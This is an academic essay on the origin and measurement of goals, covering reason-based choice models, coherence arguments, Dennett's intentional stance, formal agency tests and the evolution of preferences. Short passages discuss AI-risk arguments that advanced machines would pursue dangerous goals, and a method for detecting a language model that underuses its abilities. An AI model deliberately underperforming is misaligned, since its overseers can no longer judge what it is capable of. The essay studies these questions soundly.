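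In one of their examples, a person comparing health care systems might be motivated by two reasons, universal access to care and low cost to himself. His weighing relation ranks both reasons together first, universal access alone second, low cost alone third and neither last. If both reasons motivate him, he prefers an expensive system that covers everyone to a cheap one that doesn't, but if only low cost motivates him, he prefers the cheap one. His preference reverses even though he has learnt nothing new about either system and his weighing relation is the same.

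Two axioms connect reasons to preferences. First, a person is indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both. Second, if a further reason starts to motivate him but is true of neither option, his preference between them doesn't change. For example, if he starts to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux, his preference between two restaurants that serve no wine stays the same. Dietrich and List prove that these axioms hold if and only if a single weighing relation generates all his preferences, whichever reasons motivate him.

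The weighing relation can contain a circle like the one McCulloch found in his rats. Dietrich and List imagine three cars, one fast and big, one fast and green, and one big and green. The buyer ranks speed above size when only those two properties motivate him, size above greenness when only those two do, and greenness above speed when only those two do. For any fixed set of reasons his preferences between the cars are transitive, so no single ranking contains the circle. The circle could not exist if the market also offered cars with every other combination of the three properties, including cars that were only fast, only big or only green.

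Dietrich and List's 2011 model uses numbers. Each option x has a position xⱼ on several dimensions, and S is the set of dimensions that currently motivate the person. Under similar axioms, and if at least three dimensions can affect her preferences, her utility is a sum over those dimensions alone:

u(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), for every dimension j in S

The value function vⱼ gives the value an agent places on each position on dimension j. The sum also works for Ruth, who has only two dimensions, her own profit and Clara's. She values Clara's profit at *a* times its amount, where *a* is 0.8. After the quarrel, Clara's profit no longer motivates Ruth, so she behaves as if *a* were 0. If they make up, it motivates her again, and she goes back to acting on an *a* of 0.8. The model explains how Ruth's behavior can shift between 0 and 0.8, but it takes the 0.8 as given, as part of her value function.

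It also takes as given which dimensions motivate her. Dietrich and List write that the 2011 model leaves open why a dimension gains or loses its force. In the 2013 paper they mention three possibilities. For a property to motivate her, a person may need only to be able to conceive of it, she may need to understand what it is like, or she may need to be paying attention to it. They leave others to develop these accounts. In *Reason-Based Rationalization*, Dietrich and List (2014) state the remaining input explicitly. Their explanation of a person's choices specifies both the properties she cares about and a "fundamental preference relation", which is how she cares about them.

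So the businessman must have ranked helping the poor highly before the crash, in the sense that he was disposed to prefer it once it motivated him. The model explains how the crash brought that disposition into play, but not how he came to have it. It still explains more than standard theory does, because it shows what would have led to a different preference. In *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) also expect their approach to help predict choices in situations nobody has observed yet, since properties can recombine in new ways.

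### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

So far we have assumed that the players want something. Some people have hoped to show, from the mathematics of utility alone, that any sufficiently rational agent must have goals. They rely on coherence arguments, which show that someone who departs from expected utility theory is following a worse strategy than he needs to. For example, a man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny to swap his tea for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee and a third to get his tea back, so he loses three pence and ends up with the drink he started with.

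Writers on artificial intelligence have used this reasoning to predict how machines much cleverer than people would behave. If we could spot an incoherence in such a machine's choices, the machine could too, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximiser. They then infer that it will pursue goals, which could be dangerous if the goals are slightly wrong. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah accepts the first step but rejects the second.

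Shah's argument depends on what utility functions may assign numbers to. A history is the whole sequence of what an agent has observed and done so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. For any policy at all, we can write down this utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Here a is an action, not the weight in the bakers' game. The agent gets 1 at every step by following its policy and would get less by doing anything else, so it maximises U. Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Each maximises a utility function and nobody can exploit it, but none seems to be trying to achieve anything.

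The same trick works for the man with the tea. His preferences form a circle only if the outcomes are tea, coffee and cocoa. If tea after three swaps is a different outcome from tea at the start, his choices are coherent, because he may like swapping drinks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is still true, but it puts little constraint on an agent's behaviour when the outcomes are whole histories and the result of each action is certain. Whichever history the agent chooses, we can always put that one at the top of its ranking.

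Finding a utility function that fits a system's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the system has a goal, just as a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl is no evidence that it wants to be there. Shah also observes that a well-known argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro about the drives of advanced machines starts with machines that have goals and concludes that they will maximise utility. It doesn't show that machines that maximise utility have goals.

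One can reply that nobody uses utility functions like U in practice. Economists and engineers usually use simple functions that assign utilities to outcomes such as profits or positions on a board. A claim that behaviour fits such a function can easily be false.

Suppose a robot runs on a track with five places in a row. At each place it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring place, so it has two options at each end and three at each place in between. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 policies in which its action depends only on where it is. Suppose we claim that the robot wants to spend as much time as possible at one particular place. There are five such goals, and each fits only one policy, which is to go straight to that place and stay there. Our claim therefore excludes 103 policies, whereas a function of Shah's kind exists for all 108. A robot that shuffles back and forth between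 the second and third places fits none of the five goals. Whatever values we give the places, shuffling is never better than going to the more valuable of the two and staying.

The reply is sound, and Shah accepts much of it. He expects an agent that maximises a utility function written explicitly inside it to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. But simplicity isn't enough, since a function that assigns 1 to every twitch is as simple as any. The function also has to be about outcomes, which no coherence argument requires. Even so, requiring every utility function to be only about outcomes would exclude some real goals. When Ruth keeps her promise to her mother, she cares about what she said years ago as well as this week's profits, so her utility function has to cover at least part of a history.

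We can thus infer from simple utilities over outcomes that the robot is heading for the third place and not the fourth, but not whether an engineer wrote that preference into the robot, or whether the preference is the robot's own in any sense beyond helping us predict what it does. The same doubts arise when researchers fit utility functions to the choices of language models, whose preferences nobody wrote down as a list of payoffs.

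## Whether goals belong to the system or to the observer's description

Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. But if we assume that a chess computer wants to win, we can predict many of its moves without knowing anything about its program. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way. If he was right, people who ask where goals really come from may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

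### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about a thing's material. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it "as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018). We work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true.

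Different stances suit different systems. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a thrown stone more easily than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, which leaves the curve to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near 20 degrees". Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than a mechanical one, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

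Dennett denied that goals therefore exist only in the minds of people who find them useful. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. A chessboard has a pattern because "alternate black and white" is shorter than a list of 64 colours. If someone paints three squares the wrong colour, the pattern is still there, with three exceptions. Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, one of them tolerating more exceptions to get a simpler rule, and he thought there might be no further fact about which of them was right.

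Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour particle by particle. They could forecast every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dialled and every vibration of his voice as he placed an order, but they would miss that many other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market. Jonas had imagined a similar observer to show that science couldn't find purposes. Dennett concluded instead that purposes are real patterns, which the Martians overlook because they describe the world in too much detail.

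His defence avoids a regress. If a bacterium had a goal only when somebody found it useful to say so, that usefulness would depend on the person's own goals, which would exist only if somebody else found it useful to attribute them. But if the pattern is real without an observer, bacteria could have had goals for billions of years before anyone existed to describe them.

A real pattern still has causes, though an observer's record may not show them. The visitor's temperature log, for example, didn't show who or what had set the dial to 20. So even if a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, we can ask what made the behaviour follow that pattern and not another. Dennett looked to natural selection for an answer. His view therefore leaves the content and origin questions open, but it makes the ownership question hard to ask, because Ruth and her hired manager follow the same pattern when they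 set prices.

### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can determine whether something is an agent without first making several choices. They adapt a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues, which has four conditions:

1. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. It is the source of its own actions.
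3. It has goals or norms.
4. It adjusts what it does in pursuit of them.

Abel and colleagues argue that someone has to choose a standard for each condition, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be unclear. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The source of an action can be equally unclear. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, and a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall, but whether a causal model contains an agent at all can depend on which variables are chosen.

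Anything with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that gives the same output whatever the temperature could be said to have the goal of giving that output, and a rock to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Shah found the same problem with utility functions. Researchers who infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour also face it, because a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. They usually add a further principle, such as a preference for simple rewards. Abel and colleagues conclude that only a principle of this kind can separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

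Adjustment can mean responding to conditions or changing the rule for responding to them. A driver who always stops at red lights and goes at green ones adjusts only in the first sense.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of standard arbitrary, which goes further than their examples justify. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A woman walking along a train may be moving at 3 miles an hour relative to her seat and 63 relative to the track, but neither speed is a matter of opinion. Physicists have an exact rule for converting one speed into the other. No such rule exists for agency yet, and Abel and colleagues leave both a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof of their claim to future work.

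Some frames are also better than others. If we drew a boundary around the front half of a cat and the cushion it was sitting on, we could predict very little about the resulting system. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's stance could give us a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. The choice would then depend on the world as well as on the chooser.

### Comparing agents with devices

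Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They start with a record of a system's inputs, x, and outputs, y, and consider two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that gives an output for each situation, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. M_d is the probability of the outputs given the inputs if the system is a device, averaged over many possible devices, and M_g is the same probability if it is an agent, averaged over many possible goals. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

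P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. For the possible devices, each move depended on the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. There were 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion rules that assign exactly one move to each situation. Each possible agent had one of just four goals, each tied to a different balloon, and sometimes made mistakes.

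The calculated odds were more than 200 million to one for a device when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 940 to one for an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds were still nearly 100,000 to one for an agent, because it is hard to reach that balloon at all by reacting to whatever is in front of the triangle.

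In one trial, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned back and went to the green one. The odds favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one if the possible agents could change goals on the way, but favoured a device by about a trillion to one if they had to keep the same goal throughout. The triangle's moves were the same in both cases, so whether it counted as an agent or a device depended entirely on which agents the researchers had allowed.

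The method therefore needs a boundary, a model of the surroundings, a list of goals, a list of devices and a starting weight for each. Replacing the lists with every rule that a computer could follow creates a problem, because one such rule is a program that reads a goal and plans how to reach it. As Orseau and colleagues note, describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description, so a long record of clever behaviour can't push the odds in favour of an agent beyond a fixed limit. They suggest also penalising explanations that take long to compute, which greatly weakens this result.

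### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a record of what a system has done can't distinguish purpose from luck. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is the best possible shape for blocking it, but the rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

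In the example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3.

An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. A mouse that only had a habit of going right would keep going right in both cases.

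The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants as an end in itself. Suppose the mouse starts getting cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If changes in the ice then stop affecting its choice of direction, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Suppose instead that the mouse slides at random whichever way it sets off. If moving the cheese then stops affecting its choice, it had been choosing for the sake of the results.

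Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies every decision and what it is for, given five assumptions. These include that agents always choose the best policy available, and that the experimenter can change each part of the situation at will, in a way the agent can learn about. The experimenter must also choose which variables to measure, and Kenton and colleagues agree, in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote, that the result depends on this choice. But the procedure doesn't need a list of possible goals, because the experimenter discovers the goal by seeing which changes the system responds to.

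A thermostat by itself fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process of designing it together count as an agent. Similarly, a neural network that has finished training generally won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, but training with the new effects would have produced a different network. Kenton and colleagues write that simple agents "often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them". They agree with Jonas about the torpedo, but they reach the conclusion by experiment and don't mention needs.

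The same reasoning gives an awkward result for instinct. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. If pushing them out started to make the foster parents abandon the nest, the chick would presumably still do it, though cuckoos might stop over many generations. By this criterion, the agent is the chick together with its evolutionary history, but few people would say that the chick's goal belongs partly to its ancestors.

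*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this criterion. The definition concerns how a system behaves and leaves open whether it experiences anything.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and three colleagues proposed a number for how strongly a system pursues a given goal. They measure how well we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues that goal, compared with guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, where EU(d) is the expected utility of option d, the assumed agent chooses d with probability

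p(d) = exp(β EU(d)) / Σ exp(β EU(d′)), summed over every option d′

The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses the better option. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the best. Among all the ways of choosing that achieve the same expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal. The system's goal-directedness is the average of

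log₂ p(d) + log₂ n

over the choices it actually makes, using whichever β gives the highest average.

The mouse on the ice has two options, worth 0.7 and 0.3. If it always goes right, it scores 1 bit for cheese, the highest score with two options. If it goes right eight times in ten, it scores about 0.28 bits, and if it chooses at random, it scores 0. It also scores 0 if its choice has no effect on whether it gets cheese, because p(d) is then a half for every β.

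This calculation needs a causal model, a set of options and a utility function. If nobody knows the utility function, researchers can search a class of functions for the one that predicts best, but they have to choose the class. Testing only one situation can also mislead them. If the cheese is on the right, a mouse that always goes right by habit scores a full bit for pursuing cheese, and researchers have to move the cheese to reveal the mistake.

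### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a grid without any cheese. Every path is equally useless for getting cheese, so MacDermott's measure gives a score of 0 both to a mouse that searches for it and to one that wanders about. That score is sensible for the mouse's influence over cheese, but the mouse may still want some.

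A second mouse makes the measurement harder. Suppose each mouse can smell the cheese and see which way the other goes. If one heads away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To interpret its behaviour, we have to know what it thinks the other mouse will do, which depends on what the other mouse thinks of it. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become impractical. But they say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent, and the difficulty of calculating next month's weather doesn't make the weather subjective.

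Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. An experimenter could replace the cheese with bread, or feed the mouse beforehand, and each test would exclude some descriptions of the goal, but finer distinctions would always remain. There may be no answer for some of them, since a mouse that has only ever met cheddar may have no preference about mozzarella. That makes its goal vague, but a vague goal can still be real, just as a hill is real although nobody can say exactly where it ends.

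Other researchers look for goals inside the system. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, for example, train a second program, called a probe, to recognise goal-directedness from a neural network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and that part of the goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and nothing inside it would correspond to cheese.

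Rajcic and Søgaard tested a version of this approach by training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then training probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. The experiment can't establish this, because a network's weights determine everything it does. If the two groups of networks sort any examples differently, a researcher could tell them apart by running them on those examples, so the information must be in the weights in a form the probes couldn't use. It is also doubtful whether a network that only sorts points into two groups has a goal at all. Xu and Rivera's probes also used activity rather than raw weights.

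Rajcic and Søgaard think that a measurement of goal-directedness tells us only how well a formal model fits a system. That may be true, but how well a model fits can itself be an objective fact. They also report a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, unlike the simpler measures, distinguishes a language model that can't do a task from one that can but doesn't fully use its abilities. The method first tests what the model can do, then compares what it does in a larger task with the best it could have done given those abilities.

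### Two animats with the same behaviour

All these behavioural measures would give the same result for two systems that behave identically in every possible situation. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Albantakis argues that such systems could still differ in whether their goals are their own. She discusses an experiment in which simulated organisms called animats moved left and right to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid falling blocks of size 3. An animat's brain could have up to two sensors, two motors and four other elements, and the animats that performed best left the most offspring. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 separate populations had produced animats that never made a mistake.

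Seven of the 13 had brains in which signals travelled only one way, from the sensors towards the motors. In the other six, some elements also sent signals back to one another. Albantakis compares one brain of each kind using integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how much the parts of a system affect one another. Its measure, Φ, is roughly the information about the system's past and future states that is lost if we cut the system at its weakest point. In the one-way brain, Φ is zero because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. In the other brain, two elements that affect each other have a Φ above zero, so they count as a single causal unit with its own boundary.

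If integrated information theory is right, this boundary doesn't depend on an observer's choice, which would weaken the first part of Abel and colleagues' argument. But the theory is controversial, and it isn't obvious why a loop between two elements should make a goal belong to an animat. Two switches wired together so that each affected the other wouldn't want anything, and Albantakis doesn't claim they would. She thinks integration is necessary for having goals of one's own but far from sufficient, and that we don't yet know how a system could experience a goal.

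Whether or not either brain is a unit, the experimenters had also chosen the goal for both animats when they decided which blocks counted as food. Under a different rule for leaving offspring, the animats would have evolved to catch different blocks.

### Adopting a goal from one's own behaviour

An observer's description could also help create a goal if the system is its own observer. The essay *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* suggests that people acquire many of their values by looking back at what they have done, working out what a consistent agent would have been trying to achieve, and then adopting that as a goal. It calls this the FIAT hypothesis, for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos". The goal is fictitious at first because the person wasn't pursuing it, but it becomes real when they start pursuing it.

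For example, people who have agreed to display a small sign in their front garden are much more likely to agree later to a big, ugly one with a similar message. On the FIAT hypothesis, they notice that they have already done something for the cause and conclude that they care about it. The fear of death might arise similarly. A child avoids pain, injury, illness and being trapped, and later comes to see death as an extreme form of them all.

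These examples have other explanations. For example, people may display the sign to impress their neighbours. The essay proposes testing this by checking whether they still act on the cause when nobody is watching. It also reports contrary evidence that people who have done something good sometimes feel entitled to do something bad afterwards.

A more basic problem is that any past behaviour fits many goals. The essay suggests that infants' special interest in snakes might lead them to conclude that snakes are dangerous, but asks why they don't conclude instead that snakes are good to eat, or that human faces, which also interest them, are a threat. Without a rule for choosing among interpretations, the hypothesis could explain any value a person ended up with. The essay acknowledges this, quoting a remark that "interpretation needs a criterion".

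Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, describe a program that has a criterion for identifying a goal. One part of the program, the executor, stacks three blocks, with A on B and B on C, without any explicit representation of a goal. Another part, the observer, monitors the executor. It assumes that each run ends in success, and identifies the goal as whatever is true at the end of every run but not true all the time.

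The executor stacked the blocks on any one of four places on a table, starting from each of the 120 possible arrangements. The observer inferred that the goal was to have A on B, B on C and nothing on A. Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that the last part is doubtful, because nothing can be on A once the three blocks are stacked in that order. The method also requires the observer to see enough varied examples. If the executor had always built the stack on the second place, the observer would have included that place in the goal.

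Botelho and colleagues then gave a planning program the inferred goal and what the observer had learned about the effects of each move. The planner produced shorter solutions than the executor, which sometimes took two moves where one would have done. The inferred goal, which began as a description of the executor's behavior, now determined what the planner did.

Some researchers argue that a system can have concerns of its own if it sees itself as having goals, even if it only follows rules. In their view, bacteria only follow rules too, and any meaning in a bacterium's behaviour is in the mind of whoever is watching. A program that describes its own behaviour is its own observer, so its goals no longer depend on anyone else's description. They call these concerns "cold", meaning that the program has information about what matters to its goals but doesn't feel anything.

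This partly answers the question of whose goal it is, because the goal now guides the program's own planning. But the programmers decided the order of the blocks when they wrote the executor, and they supplied the assumption that every run ends in success. They also had to connect the description to a planner, because a program can describe itself as stacking blocks without having that as a goal. This connection plays the same role as the desire to play that McCulloch gave his chess machines.

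The FIAT hypothesis also requires behaviour to interpret before any goals are adopted. For people, the essay starts with inborn tendencies, such as turning away from pain and looking for food when hungry, which it attributes to evolution.

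## Natural selection as a source of goals

People avoid pain and seek food long before they have any behaviour of their own to interpret. Natural selection might explain these tendencies without assuming a goal. It requires only that things differ, that they pass on their differences when they reproduce, and that some of those differences affect how many descendants they leave.

### Fitness in place of payoffs

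In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to fights between animals. In their version, players inherit their strategies instead of choosing them, so each individual is "programmed" to behave in a certain way, as Alger (2023) puts it in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*. The payoffs are fitness, the expected number of offspring, instead of utility.

A biologist can measure fitness by counting an animal's offspring, whereas the chess player's utilities have to be worked out from choices. Fitness also has a common scale, which utility lacks, because three offspring are the same number whichever animal has them.

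The replicator equation describes how strategies spread:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is the average fitness of its users, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. A strategy becomes more common if its users leave more offspring than average and rarer if they leave fewer.

### Hawks and Doves

Suppose two animals of the same species meet over a piece of food worth 2 units of fitness. An animal that plays Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its fitness by 4 units. An animal that plays Dove makes threats but runs away if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 4, so each loses 1 on average. When two Doves meet, each is equally likely to get the food, so each gains 1 on average.

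| Fitness gained by | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

These numbers are changes to the fitness the animals would have had without the meeting. If p is the share of Hawks, a Hawk gains −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p on average, and a Dove gains 1 − p. The replicator equation then becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

If one animal in ten is a Hawk, Hawks gain 1.7 on average and Doves 0.9, so Hawks spread. If nine in ten are Hawks, Hawks lose 0.7 on average while Doves gain 0.1, so Hawks become rarer. The population settles at half Hawks, where both types gain 0.5 on average.

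Each animal could instead play Hawk half the time. This is an evolutionarily stable strategy, Maynard Smith and Price's term for a strategy that does better than any rare mutant once nearly everyone uses it. A mutant that plays Hawk more or less often does as well as the other animals do against the rest of the population, but worse than they do against mutants like itself.

The players in this game don't need to want anything. The equation is the same for animals that long for the food and for plants that compete for light. The population isn't aiming at an even split either. It settles there because the even split is an equilibrium, like the marble's place at the bottom of its bowl. If every animal played Dove, each would gain 1, twice what it gets at the even split, but the first Hawk to appear would gain 2 and its offspring would spread.

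The game nevertheless explains why animals fight as often as they do, and it predicts when they would fight less. If an injury reduced a Hawk's breeding success by 8 instead of 4, only a quarter of the population would play Hawk. This effect on breeding determines how much an injury matters to a Hawk, whereas in the bakers' game we had to decide how much each sister cared about the other.

Alger observes that when everyone uses an evolutionarily stable strategy, we can describe each individual as if it were choosing whatever maximises its own fitness. But this is still an observer's description, and it fits an animal with an inherited habit of attacking as well as one that wants the food.

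### How preferences can evolve

Alger doubts that evolution could have given people a separate strategy for every kind of interaction. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari helped start the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people inherit preferences rather than strategies. Preferences guide people's choices, those choices affect how many offspring they have, and the preferences that lead to more offspring spread.

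We might expect the most successful people to be those who care only about their own fitness, but Alger gives an example in which they are not. Two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other y, the first has fitness

w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x²

Each person's fishing leaves less for the other. If both maximise their own fitness, each puts in an effort of 4 and has a fitness of 16.

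Suppose a spiteful mutant appears, who maximises her own fitness minus half of her neighbour's. Her fishing effort is above 4, and her neighbour, who can see that she is spiteful, cuts back because there are fewer fish to catch. Her effort settles at about 4.52 and his at about 3.87. Her fitness is 16.02 and his is 14.98, so spite spreads while it is rare.

This level of spite doesn't take over completely, because two people who have it get a fitness of only 14.81 each. The stable preference gives the other person's fitness a weight of −1/5. Everyone then puts in an effort of about 4.17 and has a fitness of about 15.6, lower than before spite appeared.

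The mutant's advantage depends on her neighbour knowing that she is spiteful. If people can't observe one another's preferences, the neighbour will keep his effort at 4. She will respond with 4.5, which gives her a fitness of 15.75, and spite will die out. Alger reports a general result that people who maximise their own fitness resist almost any mutant when preferences are hidden and people meet at random.

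If partners can see each other's preferences and one's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a whale hunt, selection favours some altruism. An altruist is sure to work hard, which encourages her partner to work hard too.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied cases between these extremes in 2007. Suppose everyone hunts hares, although two people who hunted a stag together would both do better. Nobody gains by hunting a stag alone, so the habit of hunting hares is stable when preferences are hidden. But if mutants occasionally recognise each other, they might hunt a stag together when they do and hunt hares otherwise. Dekel and his colleagues found that even a very rare signal could upset such an equilibrium if it fully revealed the other person's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that the equilibrium remains stable if the signal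 reveals almost nothing, however often people receive it.

These results also depend on how people act on their preferences. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton note that the models usually assume people play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could better satisfy their own preferences if only they changed strategy and everyone else kept theirs. They consider this an artificial restriction on what people might do.

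In all these models, a mutation replaces one preference with another in people who already act on preferences. The models explain why spite or kindness spreads, but not how anything came to have preferences.

### Partly moral preferences

So far we have assumed that people meet at random. But they often deal with relatives and neighbours, who are more likely than strangers to have inherited the same preferences. Economists call this assortative matching and measure it by r, the probability that someone with a rare mutation meets someone else who has it. If people meet at random, r is 0, and if they deal only with full siblings, it is about a half.

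Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, looked for preferences that would be stable when people couldn't observe what others wanted. They found this utility function:

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) w(x, y) + κ w(x, x)

The first part is the player's fitness given what the other person actually does. The second is what her fitness would be if the other person acted as she does. Alger and Weibull compare this with Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow. They call a person with these preferences *Homo moralis*, and κ is her degree of morality. They find that selection favours a degree of morality equal to r.

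A rare mutant who uses strategy z in a population that uses x meets another mutant with probability r and an ordinary member of the population otherwise, so her average fitness is (1 − r) w(z, x) + r w(z, z). If κ equals r, the rest of the population already chooses the strategy that maximises this expression, so no mutant can do better.

In the Hawk–Dove game, players with these preferences play Hawk with probability (1 − κ)/(2(1 + κ)), which is half the time if κ is 0, one time in six if κ is 1/2, and never if κ is 1. Players don't have to know whether their opponent is a relative.

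This gives a possible answer to how much two sisters who run rival bakeries should care about each other. If their profits stood for fitness and κ were a half, each would charge the high price two weeks in three. They would do the same in one of the equilibria we found earlier, where each sister valued the other's profit half as much as her own.

These preferences, which selection can favour, don't always fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as Alger and Weibull (2012) point out in an earlier version of *Homo Moralis*. Against opponents like herself, a player with κ of a half would rather play Hawk with probability 1/6 than always or never play it. Someone who maximises expected utility may be indifferent between a gamble and its possible results, but never prefers the gamble to all of them.

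The result is in dispute. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample and a way to repair the result. It also argues that the result fails if people can randomise between strategies in equilibrium. Any stable preference would then produce the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, which values the other person's actual payoff.

### Why evolution would build utility functions

The models of preference evolution do not explain why an animal should have preferences instead of fixed responses. The economist Arthur Robson thinks animals have preferences because they face complicated or new situations.

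*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) compares two ways an animal could inherit its choices between foods. Suppose the animal might meet any two of 100 kinds of food. It could inherit the right choice for each pair, which would require 4,950 separate instructions. Or it could inherit a value for each food and always choose the food with the higher value, which would require only 100 values and a way to compare them.

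Values also help an animal learn. In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes, great tits chose between two sources of food without knowing how often each would yield any. They gave up some food at first to find out which source was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest possible return. An animal with a fixed preference for one source would have done badly whenever the other was better.

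Selection depends on offspring, but Robson argues that animals value food because they have too few offspring to learn from. A bird that judged feeding places by how many chicks it raised after using each one would probably die before it found out which was best. But it can compare meals every day, and its liking for food reflects the effects of food on a great many ancestors. Robson compares this with the chess computer Deep Blue, which couldn't follow most lines of play to the end of the game, so it scored the pieces left on the board.

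In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) similarly argue that selection can build in a desire for food because food has been good for animals throughout their history. They add that only the animal can get information about where food is today.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson shows that a simple rule based on the right utility function lets an individual adapt to any unknown pair of gambles. Conversely, he proves that any rule that did equally well in every case would have to behave as if it contained that function. This second result concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't prove that the individual's brain contains anything like a utility function.

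Robson finds some evidence in neuroscience for a single scale of feelings. In a 1997 experiment, people drew cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains and occasional moderate losses, and were profitable overall. The other two gave larger gains but occasional huge losses, and lost money overall. Healthy people began to choose the profitable decks before they could explain why, and their skin showed signs of emotion about the bad ones. People with damage to part of the frontal lobes showed no such response, and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were worse. These results suggest that feelings help guide choices, but not that all feelings form a single scale.

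Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, argues that Robson ignores useful ideas from other evolutionary research, and that these ideas give a rather different picture of human behaviour. Evolution might, for instance, have given people many specialised mechanisms and rules of thumb instead of one utility function. Robson shows why flexible choice is useful, but several kinds of mechanisms could provide it.

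### Teleonomy

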